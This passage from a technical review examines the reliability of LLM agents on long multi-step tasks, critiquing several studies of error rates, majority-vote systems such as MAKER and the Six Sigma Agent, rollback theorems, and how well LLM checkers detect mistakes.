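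Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without a timing are within a factor of four. Some hard tasks therefore end up among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, which flattens the curve. When METR tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon rose to about a sixth of its 50% horizon, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

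METR's finding that horizons are growing quickly does not depend much on these errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

Researchers could test whether the hazard falls within runs by calculating it separately for each task, or at least for tasks of similar difficulty, before combining the results. The ALFWorld records of Lin and colleagues would allow this, although those runs are short.

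### A study that reports accelerating failure

Khanal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Ord. They gave ten openly available models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks came in four lengths, based on how long a human was estimated to need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (at least 2 hours). Each model tried each task three times with each of two kinds of supporting software, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

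With the simpler software, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues argue that success fell faster than p^n predicts, treating a medium task as two short ones in a row and a long task as four. They give one example for each length. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, which predicts 28.6% on medium ones, but it managed only 12.1%. Qwen3-30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on long ones, but it managed 22.2%.

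Most of the other models do not fit the claim on long tasks:

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
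| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Of the other two, only Qwen3-30B clearly did worse, since GLM-4.5 Air's shortfall is well within the margin of error. Eight models also beat the prediction when it is compared with a slightly different set of success rates listed in the paper. The claim holds up better on medium tasks, where six of the ten models did worse than predicted, although GLM-4.5 Air fell short by only a fraction of a point.

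Averaging the models' success rates before forecasting exaggerates how far they beat the forecast. Raising the average rate of 76.3% to the fourth power gives 34%, compared with a measured 50.5%. Forecasting each of the ten models separately and then averaging gives 46%, because the strong models keep succeeding after the weak ones have almost stopped. Most of the gap between 34% and 50.5% therefore comes from averaging over unequal models.

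The prediction also depends on the assumption that a long task equals four short ones. Measured by human time, the upper limit for long tasks is 24 times that for short ones. If the hazard per human minute were constant, DeepSeek V3 would be expected to succeed on 17% of long tasks, but it succeeded on 84.8%. Every model's success rate fell far more slowly than a constant hazard per human minute would predict. The same results can therefore suggest a rising or a falling hazard, depending on how task length is measured.

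Six of the ten models did better on very long tasks than on long ones. If a very long task were a long task with more work added, this could happen only by chance, since an agent would have to complete the long part first. Tasks in the different length groups evidently differ in more than length. In document processing, the average share of each task that agents completed barely changed from short tasks to very long ones (0.74 to 0.71), while in software engineering it fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

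Khanal and colleagues attribute the failures to errors that persist once an agent has gone wrong. They point out that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. But these runs failed near their beginning, so the figures suggest that longer tasks also start with harder work and can't show that the agent became less reliable as it went on.

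Persistent errors alone would not make success fall faster than p^n either, as the two-state chain showed. Persistence lowers success only if agents would otherwise have recovered from their mistakes, and the success rates do not measure how often agents recovered.

### Meltdowns

Khanal and colleagues also looked for meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and begins to repeat itself, contradict what it has seen or invent results. They measured the variety of tools in the agent's last five calls using entropy, which is zero if all five calls use the same tool and rises as the calls spread over more tools. They counted a meltdown when entropy was above 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools in five calls, and had risen since five calls earlier.

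| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4% | 10% | 5% | 19% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4% | 7% | 4% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 1% | 4% | 2% | 0% |

The other six models had rates of 2% or less at every length. In very long runs, meltdowns typically began around step 17 for DeepSeek V3 and step 24 for MiniMax M2.5. These two models were also among the most successful on very long tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control.

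A simpler explanation is that the measure picks up varied tool use, which may be sensible. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, changes it and runs a test has used four tools in four calls. The measure also misses the most familiar kind of breakdown, because an agent that keeps repeating one call has an entropy of zero. Some of the models with no recorded meltdowns may have been stuck in such loops.

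Longer runs contain more groups of five calls, and each group is another chance to pass the threshold, so the meltdown rate could rise from 4% to 19% even if the risk at each step stayed the same. Comparing the rate per step in early and late parts of the same runs would show whether the risk grows.

### One average for unequal models

Pooling also explains why the projections in Mittal's study of nine models are much higher than its average success rate implies. Mittal reports an average success rate of 0.61 per step and uses the p^n formula to project how often agents would complete longer tasks. The projections fall from 0.42 for 8 steps to 0.24 for 100 steps, but a single rate of 0.61 would give only 0.02 for 8 steps and practically zero for 100.

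The projections make sense if Mittal applied the formula to each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. For example, suppose that agents never fail in 24% of the combinations, succeed at 94.5% of steps in another 28%, and succeed at only 22% of steps in the remaining 48%. These invented figures give an average success rate per step of 0.61, as in the study, and reproduce the projections almost exactly.

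| Number of steps | 8 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal's projection | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Single rate of 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Invented mixture | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Many other mixtures would fit equally well, so the match doesn't prove that Mittal calculated the projections this way, though the released data could confirm it. Some form of averaging over unequal rates is still the most likely explanation, because no single constant rate can produce a curve that falls so steeply at first and then flattens.

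The implied hazard falls sharply as the projections get longer, averaging about 10% per step over the first 8 steps, 2% between steps 8 and 15, and 0.3% between steps 30 and 100. But the formula assumes a constant hazard for each combination, and Mittal reports that accuracy declined within the actual runs.

After 100 steps, nearly all of the projected success comes from combinations in which the agent almost never failed, so the figure of 0.24 does not describe a typical agent in the study. It also depends on small differences in per-step success rate that are hard to detect in short runs. An agent that succeeds at 99.5% of steps would complete 85% of tasks with 32 operations, the most that Mittal tested, but 61% of tasks with 100.

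## Systems built to keep the error rate low and constant

An agent's error rate can rise during a run as its context fills with old text and mistakes. A system can prevent this by giving the model a fresh context at every step, and can catch many of the remaining errors by repeating each step and comparing the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that combined the two methods and completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

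### A fresh call for every move

MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. Language models that had to write out the whole solution themselves usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

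MAKER makes a new call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. Under the strategy, if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with its move and the resulting positions, and these are the only parts of the reply that MAKER puts into the next prompt.

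MAKER discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or break the format rules, and queries the model again. It keeps collecting replies until one answer (the move and the new positions) has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and set k to 3. They chose this value to give a 95% chance of a perfect run, which implies that the model erred on between 0.02% and 0.4% of steps.

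Before the full run, the researchers estimated error rates for puzzles of different sizes by giving several models the correct positions at randomly chosen steps. As the number of disks grew, each model's error rate stayed about the same. This is expected when prompts contain no history, because adding a disk roughly doubles the number of moves but adds only one number to the list of positions.

These tests measured the first-error hazard, because the inputs were always correct. They don't show how often the model errs when it starts from a position produced by an earlier mistake. The full run couldn't show this either, because MAKER never accepted a wrong move.

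### How many votes a long task needs

Suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the hardest case for voting. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins by k. The winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

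1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in 96 million steps, so a million-step task has about 0.01 expected errors. At p = 0.9, the same k gives about 150 expected errors. Raising k to 9 at that p reduces them to below 0.003, but each step then needs about 11 votes instead of 5.

The required k grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At p = 0.99, increasing k by one is enough to keep reliability the same on a task 99 times as long. This assumes one step per call. If a call had to make 100 moves, it would get them all right only 37% of the time, and two wrong replies would rarely be wrong in the same way. Giving each call 1,000 moves would make the whole task more than 10,000 times as expensive, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

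Von Neumann's limit of 1/6 doesn't apply to MAKER, because he derived it for systems in which the parts that count the votes can also fail. MAKER counts votes with ordinary software, which practically never miscounts. If there is only one possible wrong answer, voting helps whenever p, the chance that a single reply is right, is above one half. If the wrong replies differ from each other, the right answer only has to be the most common one.

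When the most common answer is wrong, more votes make an error more likely. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60%, the right answer wins the vote 16% of the time at k = 4 and 4% of the time at k = 8. One such step will probably make a run fail, whatever its length.

Steps that are merely harder than average can also cause a disproportionate share of the errors. Suppose that a run has a million steps, and the error rate is 10% on one step in a hundred and 1% on the rest. The average is 1.09%, and if every step had that rate, k = 4 would give about 0.015 expected errors over the run. With the uneven rates, it gives about 1.5, nearly all from the hard steps. Raising k to 6 on every step reduces this to about 0.02 but takes about 50% more votes. A system can therefore tolerate a varying error rate as long as k is large enough for the hardest steps, but its designers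 can't tell from the average rate how hard those steps are.

### Steps that go wrong more than once

Separate calls with the same prompt draw their replies independently, but both replies are more likely to be wrong when the step is hard. If the model errs on 0.1% of steps and all steps are equally hard, two replies will both be wrong on about one step in a million. If the same errors all fall on 1% of the steps, where the model errs 10% of the time, both replies will be wrong on about 100 steps in a million.

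Meyerson and colleagues checked for such repeated errors by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step was wrong both times. This is weak evidence, because the double-failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 300 steps in the full run. If all steps were equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps of the full run at most. There were more double failures than that, and many more when long replies were allowed and a program repaired faulty formatting instead of rejecting it.

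Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of double failures but hardly changed the average error rate. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were rare, but roughly 10% of them were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long reply, the model misread which disks it could move, found three moves it took to be legal when the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

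Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. Disk 2 was at the top of one peg and should have moved. In some replies, the model mistook the largest disk on that peg, number 14, for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies made the same illegal move but listed the resulting positions in two different ways, so MAKER counted them as two rival answers, which probably helped the right answer win. Both versions passed the format check because each listed all 20 disks exactly once. A few lines of code enforcing the puzzle's rules would have rejected them, but many real tasks have no such simple rules.

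*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, "confabulation consensus", in which a hidden bias pushes many agents towards the same wrong answer on some questions. Extra votes can't correct the error, just as they can't when copies of an agent all misread the same instructions. If such a bias affected one step in 10,000, a million-step task would contain about 100 errors even with voting. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or mixing different models. This may help because a misreading may depend on the exact wording or on the model.

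### What the task has to provide

In the Towers of Hanoi, someone already knew how to divide the work into steps, what information each step needed, and which strategy to follow. In *Position*, Meyerson and Qiu (2025) use the term "oracle decomposition" for a division that the analyst simply assumes. In one of their examples, agents remove the errors from a large program by looking at one function at a time. This takes far less work than rereading the whole program for each error, but it requires every function to have a short, complete and correct description of what it should do, which many real programs lack.

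The information passed between steps must also be complete. MAKER's prompt has to include the previous move because the model otherwise couldn't tell which half of the strategy applies. On less structured tasks, it may be unclear what a later step will need, and the carried-over state in Mittal's experiment probably left something out.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a less extreme division, in which each agent takes several steps and then writes a summary for its successor. If the task description takes 2,000 tokens, each summary 1,000 and each step 500, and every agent takes ten steps, no agent ever reads more than 8,000 tokens. A single agent would be reading about 500,000 by step 1,000. These handoffs limit context degradation, but the model assumes that steps fail independently given their context length and thinking budget, so it leaves out the case where a wrong figure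 in one summary misleads every later agent.

An early error can affect later steps even when the steps are known in advance. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies agents that work out the value-added tax on a transaction by classifying it, then finding the jurisdiction, the rate and any exemptions. A wrong classification can bias all the later decisions, even if each later agent reasons correctly from what it receives. Voting on the classification would help only if the agents usually classified correctly.

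MAKER's design therefore suits work like updating account balances or converting records one at a time, where the next step is known and a few values describe the current state. It is much less suited to web research or repairing unfamiliar software, because the agent has to work out the next step from what it finds and can't be sure which details will matter later.

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step towards having agents break down tasks themselves, using multiplication problems. Agents proposed ways to split each problem in two, voted on the proposals, solved the parts, and voted again on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication splits naturally into smaller multiplications and additions, so these results are weak evidence about open-ended tasks.

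### A guarantee that lets the error rate vary

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that voting can work without a constant error rate. Their theorem requires that, at every step of a run with no mistakes so far, the right answer is more likely than each wrong one by at least a margin γ. If there are n steps, at most A possible wrong answers per step, and an acceptable chance δ that the run fails, it is enough to draw

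m = 2 ln(An/δ)/γ²

independent replies per step and accept the most common answer. The chance that a given wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the right one is at most e^(−mγ²/2). Adding this up over all wrong answers and all steps gives a total of at most δ.

For a million steps, one wrong alternative and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires 36 replies per step if γ is 0.98 (a 1% error rate), 53 if γ is 0.8, and about 3,400 if γ is 0.1. MAKER needs only about four votes in the first case because it stops as soon as one answer is clearly ahead, while the theorem fixes the number in advance.

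The theorem puts no condition on what happens after a mistake. If every vote so far has been right, no later step starts from a faulty history, so it doesn't matter how badly the model would have performed with one. A limit on the first-error hazard is enough, provided the right answer also keeps its lead. The double failures in MAKER's run show that γ varies between steps, and the guarantee depends on its smallest value. These failures are consistent with the theorem's assumption of independent replies.

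Zhao and colleagues also prove that sampling alone can't do much better in the worst case. Their example is a branching path in which every junction looks alike. The model is slightly more likely to take the right branch at each junction, but a wrong turn leads to more junctions of the same kind, so nothing later reveals the mistake. In that setting, halving γ always means that reliable voting needs about four times as many samples.

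In their tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out chains of 16 calculations with large numbers, in which each result fed into the next calculation. With a constant error rate of 4.9% per step, 45% of chains would be expected to be entirely correct, and 51 of 100 were. But the share of wrong replies varied sharply between calculations, so the average error rate was a poor guide to how much repeated sampling would help.

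A second method is to check the work every few steps and, if the check fails, go back to the last approved point. If a check costs c times as much as a model call and never errs, the expected cost of n steps with a check after every j is

(n/j)(j + c)(1 − ε)^(−j)

where ε is the error rate per step. For 16 steps, c = 1 and ε = 4.9%, this gives 33.6 calls with a check after every step, 24.4 with one after every four, and 38.0 with a single check at the end. In the test with checks after every four steps, the cost was 24.2.

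Zhao and colleagues don't need to assume a constant error rate or independent errors for this method. If the error rate stays between two fixed numbers whatever has happened before, the expected number of calls stays between the formula's results for those two numbers. If the rate never exceeded 10%, the 16 steps would take at most 30.5 calls on average, even if each mistake made the next one more likely. An agent can therefore be reliable even when its mistakes raise its later error rate, provided that rate stays bounded. The guarantee requires a perfect checker, which in these tests was an ordinary program that calculated the right result itself.

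When the checker is a language model, it is harder to tell what causes the gains. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems, where each problem used the previous answer. When each prompt contained only the information needed for the problem, and a second model call checked the result, all 70 chains were entirely correct. With the full history in the prompt and no check, 65 were correct, and the prompts used 11 times as many tokens. Either the shorter prompts or the checks could explain this difference, but it is small enough that it might be due to chance.

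### The Six Sigma guarantee

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, promise similar reliability for office work such as processing invoices and analysing contracts. They work for Lyzr, which sells agent software. Their system divides a task into small actions, gives each action to five small models from different companies or copies of them, groups answers with the same meaning, and takes the majority answer. If no group has at least 60% of the votes, the system draws more answers, up to 13. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions, the target of the Six Sigma manufacturing method.

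The guarantee holds if errors in different copies are independent, each copy errs less than half the time, and wrong answers rarely agree. Under these conditions, if each copy errs 5% of the time, the chance that most copies are wrong is 0.12% with five votes and about one in a million with 13.

The independence assumption fails by the system's own measurements. Patel and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of models from different families, and larger ones between copies of the same model. They also prove that, with a correlation of ρ, the error rate of the vote is at most

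(1 − ρ) × (the rate for independent errors) + ρ × (the error rate of one copy)

With ρ = 0.08 and a 5% error rate, this bound allows about 4,000 errors per million actions. At that rate, only 67% of 100-action tasks would be free of errors. The paper still states that the system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99. Its own bound guarantees 3.4 errors per million actions with 13 votes only if the correlation is no higher than about 0.00005.

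The extra votes also can't correct some errors. If three of the first five answers are wrong in the same way, the wrong answer has 60% of the votes and the system accepts it without collecting more. The calculation for 13 votes therefore doesn't apply to most actions, which the system decides with five.

The votes also split more often than the assumptions imply. About 11% of actions needed extra answers. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, two or more of the five copies would be wrong in only 2.3% of actions, and a three-to-two split would not need extra answers because it already meets the 60% rule. Some actions were probably much harder than the average suggests, or the software sometimes put equivalent answers into different groups. Confirming a rate of 3.4 per million by testing alone would require almost 900,000 actions without an error.

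The guarantees differ mainly in what they assume about errors:

| Guarantee | Errors in different copies | Error rate at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Voting formula (Meyerson and colleagues) | Independent at each step | The same everywhere and below 50% |
| Sampling theorem (Zhao and colleagues) | Independent at each step | May vary, if the right answer always leads by at least γ |
| Six Sigma Agent (Patel and colleagues) | Independent over all actions, and wrong answers rarely agree | The same everywhere and below 50% |
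| Rollback with a perfect checker (Zhao and colleagues) | No condition | May depend on the history, but stays below a fixed limit |

### Whether checkers stay reliable

Some theories assume that checks are always right when they give a verdict. The theorems in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) make this assumption, and they cover agents that sometimes fail to answer but not agents that are confidently wrong. The paper still presents MAKER as a practical example of the principle behind its theorems.

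Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when checks can err. Suppose that a check accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability r, and that an answer must pass t independent checks. The odds that an accepted answer is wrong are

(ε/(1 − ε)) × (a/(1 − r))^t

With ε = 5%, a = 10% and r = 5%, six checks leave about 0.07 errors in a million steps. This result depends on each check having an independent chance of catching the mistake. If 1% of wrong answers always pass the check, about 700 errors remain, and more checks add work without removing them.

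In practice, language models often miss mistakes. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs in which agents answered questions, searched the web or dealt with customers. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. A step that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it. Two experts working separately agreed on 89% of steps.

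Twenty language models then read the complete runs and labelled the steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps and correctly identified the first mistake, or that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. Fan and colleagues examined two models' errors in detail and found that both labelled steps helpful too often, especially neutral ones. A checker with this bias lets mistakes through, which is more dangerous than rejecting correct steps in a system that accepts whatever passes.

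The models' accuracy on individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points on the longest quarter of the runs, and their accuracy in locating the first mistake fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Gemini's accuracy stayed fairly stable with thinking but fell much more without it.

Length may not be the only reason judges do worse on long runs. In three of the four sets of tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones. Failed runs also contain many more wrong steps, so a judge that tends to label steps "helpful" will do worse on long runs even if length itself doesn't affect it. A longer run also has more steps where the first mistake could be. To isolate the effect of length, one could show a judge the same step with a short and a long history.

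If long histories do weaken checkers, one remedy is to show each checker only the current state and the proposed step, much as MAKER limits the context of its other calls. This works when the state contains everything the checker needs. But a customer-service agent may break a rule that applies because of something the customer mentioned much earlier, and a checker that isn't shown the remark can't detect the error. Another option is to train the checker. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the labelled runs, its accuracy on steps in the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

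A faulty check can also harm later work if the system saves its verdict. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes this in a group of agents that searched for proofs of open mathematical problems. The system treated a check that broke down as a rejection and required all checkers to agree, so one technical failure was enough to reject a proof. Wrong verdicts then entered the agents' shared memory, and later attempts relied on them. Because the problems were open, there was no known answer to check the verdicts against. Starting each attempt with a fresh context does not prevent this, because every attempt reads the same memory.
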